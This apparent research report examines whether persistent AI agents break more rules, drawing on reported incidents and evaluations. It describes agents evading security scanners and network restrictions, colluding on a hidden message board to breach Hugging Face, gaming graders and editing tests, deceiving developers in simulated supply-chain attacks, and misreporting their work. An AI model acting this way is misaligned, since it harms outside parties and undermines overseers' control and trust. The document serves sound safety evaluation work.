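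Detection is valuable because each failed attempt by a persistent model is another chance for someone to notice. A defender who catches one failure in ten would cut the completion rate in the calculation to 5%, and a loop doesn't solve that problem if the attacker has to regain access each time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* offers some support for concentrating on detection. Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular also found that Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

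In line with this reasoning, the NCSC tells organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be online, to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to monitor continuously for signs of intrusion. It also tells them to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. None of AISI's published ranges has yet included a human or AI team that responds to alarms, so nobody knows how far a persistent model would get against an organisation that follows all of this advice.

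## Does a model that keeps trying break more rules?

A model that keeps trying probably does break more rules, at least on tasks it can't finish by permitted means. OpenAI found that agents could be more likely to join in unauthorised activity when their tasks were harder and they had more room to think. A long run may give a model more chances to break a rule, or repeated failure may make it more likely to break one when it has the chance. No published data separate these explanations. The largest incident also had other causes, including training that had rewarded rule-breaking.

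### A result posted in public

During limited internal use, the OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture took several actions outside the scope of its task that the task's owner had not authorised. In one evaluation, it found a real improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but entrants to the contest are meant to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions that blocked outside access, a step on which earlier models gave up.

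OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The disclosure was irreversible but did little obvious harm.

In a second case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model then disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner. It explained this openly in its reasoning and in comments to the user.

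OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards and then restored limited access. It tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of those, the model tried to get into other employees' machines without a good reason. OpenAI saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks between restoring access and publishing its account.

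The best evidence here that persistence mattered is that earlier models met the same obstacle and stopped. But the newer model was also more skilled, and an earlier model might have found no way past the obstacle even after an hour. Persistence also doesn't explain why the model followed the contest's instructions over its user's. Even a model that quits easily might have posted the result publicly if nothing had blocked it.

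### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' cyber abilities on ExploitGym, a benchmark of software exploits, without its usual safety filters. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began leaving messages on a shared internal service. Some gained internet access, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

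The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most about 6% of the agents used the board.

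The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, gained administrator access to one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked the intruders out, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

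METR calls that model the "highly-persistent internal model" and estimates that it powered about 95% of the agents involved in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. OpenAI says that the two models are similar in scale, but that it had trained the internal one to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

Readers can't tell from the 95% figure whether an agent running on the internal model was more likely to join the attack, because neither METR nor OpenAI reports how many agents of each model started. Even if it was, the cause could be the training in collaboration rather than persistence, since the attack depended on agents sharing discoveries.

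METR found that agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of ExploitGym's impossible tasks. The agent that set up the main message board had discovered seven hours earlier that it could write to the shared service. By the time it posted its first request for help, it had concluded that it couldn't complete its task as intended.

Most agents METR examined recognised that the attack was outside their task. One of them reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The second reason, that peers were doing it, has little to do with persistence. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. A long, fruitless search may have led agents to the board, but other agents' discoveries and requests probably influenced what they did next.

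Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. They could have submitted those answers for full marks, because OpenAI didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer. The agents mistakenly believed that it did, so they kept searching and spent days trying to deceive a nonexistent check.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Fortune (2026) and OpenAI describe the attack as a search for the answers. Both descriptions fit most of the agents. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts.

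METR's account has several limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says the cuts didn't affect its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. AI agents did most of the analysis, and METR warns that they were often unreliable. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training or check the claims in OpenAI's own report. The most serious limit for the question of persistence is that almost all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR reviewed came from agents that had used the board, so METR couldn't compare those agents with the thousands that hadn't.

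### Earlier warnings

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files the agent couldn't reach. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried and failed to gain internet access through the shared service. Four days later, another agent used the same service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file.

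On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents' activity crashed the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

The spreadsheet case is useful evidence because the agent was doing an ordinary office task, unrelated to hacking, and the problem it met, a missing file, is common in real work. An agent working on ExploitGym is instructed to break into something, so one might expect it to break into the wrong thing occasionally.

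### AISI's count

Agents from other companies have also taken out-of-scope actions. In July 2026, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. METR notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too.

The 19 unsanctioned actions were clustered in 10 of the 122 runs. If they had fallen at random, about 18 runs would have had at least one. A run with one unsanctioned action was therefore more likely than other runs to have another. Breaking one rule may make a model more likely to break the next, or some models or tasks may be more prone to unsanctioned actions. The totals alone don't show whether the actions followed repeated failures, so they are weak evidence about persistence.

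### Exposure and escalation

Persistence could increase rule-breaking in two ways. The simpler is exposure, in which every step carries the same small risk and a longer run has more steps. If the chance of a violation at each step is p, the chance of at least one violation in n steps is

P(at least one violation) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has the same 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at every step, the chance that it breaks at least one is about 1% after 10 steps and 63% after 1,000.

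The other is escalation, in which the chance per step rises once the model has run out of permitted things to try. The table compares the two using invented numbers. In the escalation column, the chance is 0.1% at each of the first 100 steps and 1% at each step after that.

| Steps | Exposure only | With escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 200 | 18% | 67% |
| 300 | 26% | 88% |
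| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

A safety test that ended after 100 steps would give the same result under exposure and escalation. A developer who assumed exposure and projected that result to 300 steps would expect a violation in about a quarter of runs. Under escalation, the actual rate would be almost nine in ten.

The remedies also differ. Under exposure, taking fewer steps reduces the risk, and it doesn't matter much which ones the developer cuts. Under escalation, most of the risk comes after the permitted routes run out, so a developer would gain more by training the model to recognise that point and report that it is stuck. The model could still persist on tasks where it has legitimate options left.

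### Which tasks led agents astray

OpenAI's figures link the trouble to tasks for which no model had ever produced a correct answer. These made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved.

Escalation would explain this, because agents with unsolvable tasks run out of permitted routes. Exposure could also contribute, because an agent stops when it solves its task but may otherwise continue until its budget runs out. If every step carried the same risk, agents would have to take at least 47 times as many steps on the unsolved tasks as on the others to produce a gap that large. That is about the difference between an hour and two days, and METR reports that many agents ran for several days. Exposure alone could therefore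 explain the gap, but only if the average length of runs differed by that extreme amount.

Another, more ordinary explanation for the figure is that it counts tasks that agents discussed, and agents have more reason to ask for help when they are stuck. The figure doesn't show what share of the agents with unsolved tasks went on to attack anything.

"Never solved" also doesn't mean the same as "impossible". ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 270 to 360 of the tasks are impossible. If they are right, models have produced correct answers to at least 70 tasks that have no intended solution. This could have happened because OpenAI didn't check how its agents obtained their answers, in which case 198 is an underestimate of the number of broken tasks. Alternatively, the creators' estimate may be too high.

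OpenAI reports that participation in the message board and the attack could also rise with the number of reasoning tokens. Either mechanism would produce that pattern. But as the agents worked on a task, they often turned to methods further outside its limits, which favours escalation as the explanation. OpenAI hasn't published the rate of such actions at each stage of a run, so the size of the change is unknown.

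In Lee and colleagues' tasks that required breaking a rule, agents under no pressure to continue committed violations in 29.2% of runs. If every tool call carried the same risk, that rate would imply a risk of roughly 1.6% per call over the median of 22 calls, and the median of 41 calls under pressure would lead to violations in roughly 47% of runs. The actual rate under pressure was 11 points higher, so the risk per call may rise as a run continues. The evidence for this is weak, because the medians don't come from those tasks alone and the instruction to finish the job may itself have encouraged agents to break the rule.

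### Data that would tell them apart

Plotting the chance of a violation at each step can be a misleading test of whether persistence increases rule-breaking. If the plot combines different tasks, the average can rise even when no agent changes its behaviour. Suppose agents never break rules on easy tasks and have a constant 0.2% chance per step of breaking one on hard tasks. If half the agents start with each kind of task, the average chance is 0.1% at first, then doubles to 0.2% once the agents with easy tasks finish and stop.

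Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing early and late steps within the same runs. They would need to record every out-of-scope action, including failed attempts, and the point at which the agent had nothing permitted left to try. That point is hard to identify in an ordinary task. It is easier when evaluators create solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task and compare the agents' behaviour at the same step in each. If agents break more rules in the unsolvable version over the same number of steps, exposure can't be the whole explanation.

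Another test would compare one run of 1,000 steps with ten separate runs of 100 steps. Under exposure, the long run and the ten short runs together would each have a 63% chance of at least one violation. With the escalation in the table, the chance for the short runs would still be 63%, but the long run would almost certainly include a violation. The short runs must start without notes from earlier ones, because an agent that reads that its predecessor failed may escalate from the first step.

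OpenAI is well placed to do some of this work. It has already searched records of millions of runs for signs of misbehaviour, and those records should include many uneventful runs, which METR's transcripts lacked. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. Knowing whether training reinforced it would also help explain why two equally persistent models might break rules at different rates.

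### What training rewarded

OpenAI's models learned some of this behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward.

In another task, an agent had to publish a social media post that showed a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent explored its environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly. It received a reward for that too. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task has an intended solution.

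OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model and found that this kind of probing had increased over part of the run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

These findings suggest that persistence and rule-breaking can reinforce each other during training. An agent that keeps searching after the permitted routes fail is more likely to find a forbidden one that works. If the grader rewards it, the next version of the model may try that kind of route sooner. In the formula, a large n during training could then lead to a larger p afterwards. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this, but confirming it would require comparing more and less persistent models trained on the same faulty tasks.

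### Forgotten instructions

A model may also break a rule because it has forgotten the rule. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. When OpenAI trained the long-running model to remember them better, the model stayed within its limits for longer.

Forgetting, like escalation, would make violations more common late in a run. But a model that forgets its instructions can break them even when the work is going well, whereas a model escalates only when it is stuck. Evaluators could tell the two apart by repeating the rules partway through a run. If violations then fell to their early rate, forgetting would be the likely cause.

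Forgetting explains little of the Hugging Face attack, because the agents discussed at length the rule about using only the assigned flaw and put great effort into appearing to have followed it. Forgetting may have contributed to the public posting on GitHub, where the model followed the more recent or more detailed of two conflicting instructions, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the model had forgotten the other one.

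### Is persistence really the fault?

A competing explanation is that the rule-breaking comes from reward hacking, which means earning a passing grade in a way the task's designers didn't intend, and from broken tasks that encourage it. On this view, persistence only amplifies the problem. OpenAI largely agrees. It describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, and writes that persistence "can amplify misalignment".

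Several points support this reading. If a model has no tendency to break rules, p is zero and the number of steps makes no difference. A model can also cheat on its first attempt, without persistence, and AISI saw attempts to cheat from every model it tested. The agents' behaviour at Hugging Face also fits a search for a better grade better than a wish to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune.

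But amplifying a fault can matter as much as the fault itself. In the exposure example, going from 10 steps to 1,000 raises the chance of a violation from 1% to 63%, even though the model is no more inclined to break rules. Violations too rare to notice in short tests could therefore become common in long runs.

Developers also cannot rely on removing broken tasks. They can repair a benchmark, but users will still give agents tasks with dead links, missing files or instructions that conflict with the permissions they have granted. The agent with the spreadsheet faced this kind of obstacle.

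The rival reading is probably right about where the inclination to cheat comes from. But developers still can't ignore persistence after improving their graders, because some of that inclination is likely to remain, and a more persistent model has more chances to act on it.

### What the production harness changes

After the incident, OpenAI created a test of how often agents compromise systems outside their task while working on ExploitGym. The company's most encouraging result is that, in preliminary experiments, its product harness (the software around the model) and system prompt could cut this rate to less than 1% of the baseline. The baseline used the simpler prompts that OpenAI normally uses to evaluate research models.

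If this holds up, the effect is large. Reducing the risk per step by a factor of 100, from 0.1% to 0.001%, would reduce the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps from 63% to 1%. The finding would also show that a persistent model doesn't have to behave as the agents did in July.

OpenAI says only that the rate "can drop" by this much, which may describe the best result rather than the average. It doesn't give the number of runs or the absolute rates. It also attributes the drop to the Codex harness in one passage and the ChatGPT harness in another, so the set-up is unclear.

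The absolute rate matters because developers run so many agents. If 5% of agents compromised outside systems at baseline, 1% of that rate would be one agent in 2,000, or ten in a batch of 20,000. During the attack on Hugging Face, a single agent found working passwords and shared them with all the others. Ten agents would have far fewer partners than the 700 in that attack had, but the example shows why a small rate isn't necessarily safe.

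OpenAI also hasn't explained how the harness achieves this. Its system prompt for Codex encourages the model to stay within bounds, but ExploitGym's instructions already told agents to use only the assigned flaw, and many spent days trying to get around that rule. A general instruction may work better than a narrow one, or the production set-up may lead agents to give up sooner. If so, the safety gain could mean that agents fail hard tasks they would otherwise have solved. OpenAI could settle this by reporting how long the agents worked in each set-up and how many solvable tasks they completed.

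The result applies only where the production harness is used. Customers can replace it with their own, and the incident happened in research runs that didn't have it. Evaluators have good reason to remove safeguards when measuring what a model can do, but this means the most persistent models may run for days with the least protection. OpenAI is now extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to its training and evaluation runs. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate comes from applying the monitor to an attack OpenAI already knew about, and a new kind of misbehaviour may be harder to catch.

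## How do evaluators test what a model does when a task cannot be done?

Evaluators give the model a task that it can't complete by permitted means, leave a forbidden route within its reach and record how the run ends. On OpenAI's test of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol took the forbidden route about half the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In simulations run by AISI, Astra went out of scope more often than Sol. The two results are compatible, because Astra seems to respect clear limits better than Sol does but sometimes treats unclear ones as permission.

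### The parts of the test

Suppose a user asks an agent to fill in a spreadsheet with last quarter's sales from a file in a shared folder, and tells it to work only in that folder. The file is missing, but a colleague's saved password would open a finance database that holds the same figures. The run can end in five ways.

| Ending | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Honest report of failure | Reports that the file is missing and lists where it looked |
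| Request for help | Asks for the file, or for access to the database, and waits |
| Continued permitted effort | Searches the folder until the budget runs out |
| Out-of-scope action | Uses the colleague's password |
| False claim of success | Enters invented figures and reports that the job is done |

The user would want either of the first two endings. The third wastes tokens but breaks no rule, so it should be penalised in a test of over-persistence but not in a test of rule-breaking.

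The evaluator also needs a solvable version of the task. In this version, the file is in the shared folder under an old name, so a first search misses it. A model that gives up at the first setback would get a perfect score on the impossible version, and only the solvable version would show that it also gives up when the task can be done.

The model must be able to take the forbidden route, or it could pass because it lacked the skill to cheat. The evaluator must also be sure that no permitted route exists. Otherwise an agent that finds an unexpected but legitimate solution will appear to have cheated. Ruling out a permitted route is easy when the task depends on a missing file, but hard when the task is to exploit a software flaw, because a flaw thought to be unexploitable may turn out to be exploitable.

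One run can include several of these endings. An agent might ask for access, get no answer, use the password and then report that it found the file in the folder. Evaluators should therefore record the most serious action and the final report separately.

### ImpossibleBench

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, an early version of this test for programming. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and changed the automatic tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions will fail the altered tests, so a model that passes must have broken the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognises them. The pass rate therefore measures how often the model cheats, and nobody has to judge its intentions.

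GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which the researchers had altered a single expected result. On another version, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when the researchers gave it a way to stop and flag the task for a person. An evaluation without this option may therefore find much more cheating than one that includes it.

The simple score counts an honest report, a failed attempt to cheat and a false claim of success all as "did not pass", so the cheating rate doesn't distinguish the best outcome from two of the worst. The cheating being tested is also mild, since editing a test file harms nothing outside the task. In later tests, the forbidden way to finish the task involved other people's systems and accounts.

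### Cheating on ordinary cyber tasks

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, provides a baseline by measuring how often models cheat when the task does have an intended solution. In these tasks, a model had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system while staying within a stated scope. An AI monitor read each trajectory and flagged any action that was out of scope or against the rules. AISI checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified. The monitor may still miss some cases, so the rates are lower bounds.

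GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 14.1% (67 of 475 runs), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, 7.8%. In between, The Decoder lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%, GPT-5.5 at 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 9.1%. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview.

AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that training methods substantially affect it. Five models from two companies are too few to rule out a modest link. But Mythos Preview was far stronger at cyber tasks than Opus 4.7 and cheated no more often, which is evidence against the idea that cheating simply increases with skill.

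The study also shows why evaluators should classify endings by what the model did. When AISI asked the models about their actions afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, Sol's written reasoning showed no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of its cheating cases.

AISI accidentally made one task impossible by misconfiguring it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage. One run can't show how often this happens, but a deliberate impossible-task test should bring out this kind of behaviour under safer conditions.

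### OpenAI's honeypot test

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built such a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company planted a second copy of the answer in a service near the assigned target. This service is a honeypot, a decoy meant to be attacked. Reaching the planted answer takes about as much work as one of ExploitGym's easier tasks. The model should leave the decoy alone even if its legitimate attempts keep failing.

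At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI's launch announcement lists 48% for Sol, possibly because it reports each model's best score at any effort setting.

Astra scored zero, though it could probably have attacked the decoy, which is no harder than tasks it can solve. It also solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3% of runs, so at least a few of the tasks were possible and Astra didn't give up on all of them. But OpenAI counts only attacks on the decoy, so an agent that works honestly for two days gets the same score as one that quits after a minute. The card has no information on how the other 98.7% of Astra's runs ended.

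OpenAI ran several related tests in which an agent meets a barrier partway through its work. One barrier is Auto-review, a second model in Codex that can block a risky command and tell the agent not to try anything similar. Other barriers come from the environment, such as an error message denying access. In another test, an agent has a browsing task but no internet connection, only a message board full of instructions to misbehave.

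| Test | What counts against the model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym honeypot | Attacking the decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
| Auto-review | Retrying or evading a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings | Looking for a way around the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Message board | Following the improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

The 19% is Astra's worst result, and OpenAI calls the behaviour "unwanted persistence". Most of those cases had low stakes.

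Sol's violation rate on the Auto-review test was 5%, but nearly all of the violations were retries of a command much like the blocked one. Counting only actual evasion lowers the rate to 0.3%. Retrying after a random error is ordinary persistence, but here the agent had been explicitly told not to retry, so the 5% figure is the better measure.

OpenAI also tested for false claims. It gave the models questions that normally require a search while the search tool was unavailable, and checked whether the final answer mentioned this. Sol's answers omitted it ten times as often as Astra's.

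### AISI's simulations

Before Astra's release, AISI tested whether it would take a different forbidden route, the supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that others rely on. The agent worked on a difficult cyber task that earlier attempts had failed to complete, and it appeared to have internet access by mistake. Other AI models simulated every response, so the agent could not reach any real system. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block such activity, were off.

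Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

In the system card, OpenAI reports a lower rate from AISI's work. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope. Neither the card nor Help Net Security explains the gap between 12% and 29.2%. The wording of the scope made a much larger difference, as the count fell to 2 of 500 after AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly.

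According to the card, Astra tried to ask for permission first in 81% of cases. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when Astra had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. OpenAI had advertised a model that waits for the user's input on consequential decisions.

The reply "use your best judgement" is partly to blame. An employee who asks permission and gets that answer could reasonably conclude that the decision is theirs, but hardly that deceiving strangers is acceptable. AISI could measure the reply's effect by comparing it with a plain refusal and with no reply.

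### How both results can hold

How clearly the limit was stated explains much of the difference. Astra never evaded an explicit denial from Auto-review. It went out of scope in 0.4% of AISI's runs when the instructions ruled out the internet, and in 12% when they didn't mention it. It worked around 19% of the warnings, where it had to infer what the barrier was for. OpenAI similarly attributes misbehaviour in coding partly to models assuming that anything not unambiguously prohibited is allowed.

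The honeypot result doesn't quite fit this pattern. OpenAI presents the decoy as an example of an implicit restriction, yet Astra left it alone every time. Perhaps Astra has learned that attacking a test's infrastructure is wrong, but hasn't learned the same about software projects on the internet. ExploitGym's rule about the assigned flaw also makes an attack on anything else easier to recognise as cheating.

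Astra may have completed attacks more often than Sol in the simulations (29.2% versus 6.3%) partly because it is more skilled. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, so a more capable model would complete more of them even if both models started equally often. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often in general.

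A model that suspects it is being tested could also score lower on one test and higher on the other. It has a reason to leave a suspected decoy alone, but if it believes the whole internet around it is fake, it may decide that an attack harms nobody. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation.

If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that its targets are fake, AISI's result is much less worrying. But OpenAI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted out of scope. AISI was running further experiments on this question when OpenAI published the card.

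### Recognition and training

OpenAI's honeypot result is weaker evidence by the company's own standard. According to the card, an evaluation in which the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored can be treated like one it saw in training. Such reasoning was much more common in the honeypot test than in a simulation of ordinary work. When Astra reasoned this way, it mostly considered whether the task was intentionally impossible, while Sol also considered how the honeypot had been set up.

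An agent that suspects a task is impossible undermines the test less than one that suspects the task is a decoy. Agents in ordinary jobs should also notice when they can't succeed, so if an agent stops for that reason, the test has measured something useful. The result is less useful if the agent stops because it thinks someone is watching. Evaluators may not be able to tell from its written reasoning why it stopped, since OpenAI found Astra's reasoning less revealing than that of earlier models.

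Another concern is that a model may have been trained on cases similar to the tests. On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note saying that it built the Auto-review and warnings tests after Astra's training had ended. For the honeypot, it said only that it developed the test after the Hugging Face incident and made no training environments specifically to target the test or reproduce the incident. Training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they arose in other tasks.

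That kind of training is desirable, and the honeypot tests whether the model applies the lesson in a new situation. But the new situation closely resembles a well-known failure that OpenAI had good reason to fix. AISI's test used a different temptation, also drawn from real incidents, and got a very different result. A developer could pass every test modelled on past incidents and still miss the next kind of failure. Help Net Security reports that AISI calls this an urgent and open problem.

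The best check on both concerns is to test the models on ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex and had both models redo the final turn, with an AI model simulating the tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs, or about one in 1,600, and in 73 of Sol's. The gap is too large to be chance, and it was slightly larger, in relative terms, among tasks where neither model mentioned being tested. Astra therefore seems to behave better than Sol in this setting. In one of Astra's flagged runs, the user had asked for fake accounts in a test workspace. Astra was denied access through the normal route, so it wrote the accounts directly into the database.

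### What zero violations can show

A result of 0% leaves room for a real risk, and the number of runs determines how much. If the true chance of a violation in each run is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

With 100 runs and no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 3/100, or 3% (2.95% without the approximation). An evaluator could therefore see a perfect score from a model that breaks the rules in one run out of 34. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a violation.

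A small test can easily miss rare violations. Under AISI's explicit instructions, Astra committed violations in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would find none about two-thirds of the time. Even with 500 runs, the 95% range is roughly 0.05% to 1.4%.

OpenAI's card doesn't state the number of honeypot runs next to the 0%. But it reports elsewhere that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on the same test. That implies at least 400 runs, because one case in fewer than 400 would round to more than 0.2%. If all of those runs count towards the zero, the upper bound on the attack rate is about 0.75%, which would allow for up to 150 attacks in a batch of 20,000 agents.

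Even this may be too generous, because the formula assumes that the runs are independent and drawn from the conditions of real use. OpenAI planted only two kinds of decoy service, so the 400 runs provide less evidence about how the model would respond to other temptations than they would if each had used a different decoy.

AISI's headline figures may also come from small samples. The rates of 29.2% and 6.3% are consistent with as few as 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Even with so few runs, the gap between the two would be unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-5.5, which made no attacks, could still have a true attack rate of up to about 6%, so nobody could conclude that it was safer than Sol.

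### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results on internal safety tests. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* relays the account Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave The Wall Street Journal. The model misrepresented its actions to users more often than earlier versions did, and it took actions and used outside tools without asking for authorisation. It had improved on what the article calls "model laziness", but fell short of the company's threshold for release.

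This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release over the behaviours these tests look for. It also shows that a clean result for one version doesn't guarantee one for the next. GPT-6 Astra had scored 0% on the honeypot less than a month earlier, and its direct successor did worse at staying in scope, so developers need to repeat the tests for every version, including minor ones.

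The public account leaves out which tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed, by how much, and what the threshold is. Outsiders can't tell whether an impossible-task test was decisive, or whether another developer would have released the same model.

OpenAI's next release in the series makes the threshold harder to guess. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's summary of its tests, which says GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and it showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that OpenAI is losing ground if scores stay similar while recognition grows, because the scores become less trustworthy. He is right about the scores, but they could also have stayed level because behaviour in real use did. The omitted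 obstacles are a more direct problem, because a user who doesn't know the agent hit a barrier can't check how it got past.

### Could these tests train useful persistence away?

Impossible tasks could teach a model to give up without trying if developers used them in training and scored them carelessly. Suppose a developer gives one point for solving a solvable task, one point for stopping early with an honest report on an impossible one, and nothing for any other ending. The agent can't tell the two kinds apart at the start, and it would solve half of the solvable tasks if it kept working. If a share b of the tasks is impossible, giving up immediately on every task earns an average of b points per task, and working on every task earns 0.5 × (1 − b). These are equal when b is one-third, so if more than a third of the tasks are impossible, the agent does best by never trying.

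The developer can fix this by giving the same credit for an honest report whether it comes early or late. An agent that works on the tasks then scores b + 0.5 × (1 − b), which is more than b unless every task is impossible. The developer can still deduct a small amount for tokens used, so that the agent doesn't search forever.

OpenAI's honeypot penalises only attacks on the decoy, but this can indirectly reward stopping. If an agent has some chance of attacking at each step, the easiest way to improve its score is to take fewer steps. A developer who selected models by this score alone would favour ones that quit, and would notice only by checking the models' results on solvable tasks that take many attempts.

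GPT-6 Astra doesn't appear to have lost much persistence. It typically worked for almost two days on AISI's hardest cyber range. It also solved more of ExploitGym than Sol did and looked for ways around far fewer warnings. These results suggest that developers can reduce unwanted persistence without reducing the useful kind, but they don't prove it. Astra is more skilled than Sol, and that skill could have made up for a greater readiness to quit.

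By contrast, the history of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the two kinds of persistence may be hard to separate. When OpenAI reduced the model's laziness, scope violations and deception got worse. This fits that explanation if laziness means stopping before the work is done. But the new version must have differed from the old one in many other ways, and a single model is weak evidence. OpenAI could test the link by training two copies of a model that differ only in how strongly their training rewards continuing, then running both on matched solvable and impossible tasks.

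## What do model cards report about persistence now?

Model cards report some side effects of persistence but little about persistence itself. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers the most. It reports how often the model works around barriers, and an appendix repeats that test with time budgets from four minutes to a year. But it doesn't report how often Astra quits with budget left. Anthropic's cards discuss reckless and destructive actions, and Google's clearest claim about persistence is a sentence in a launch statement.

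### The cards compared

All three companies released new frontier models in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November and GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so one card covers both.

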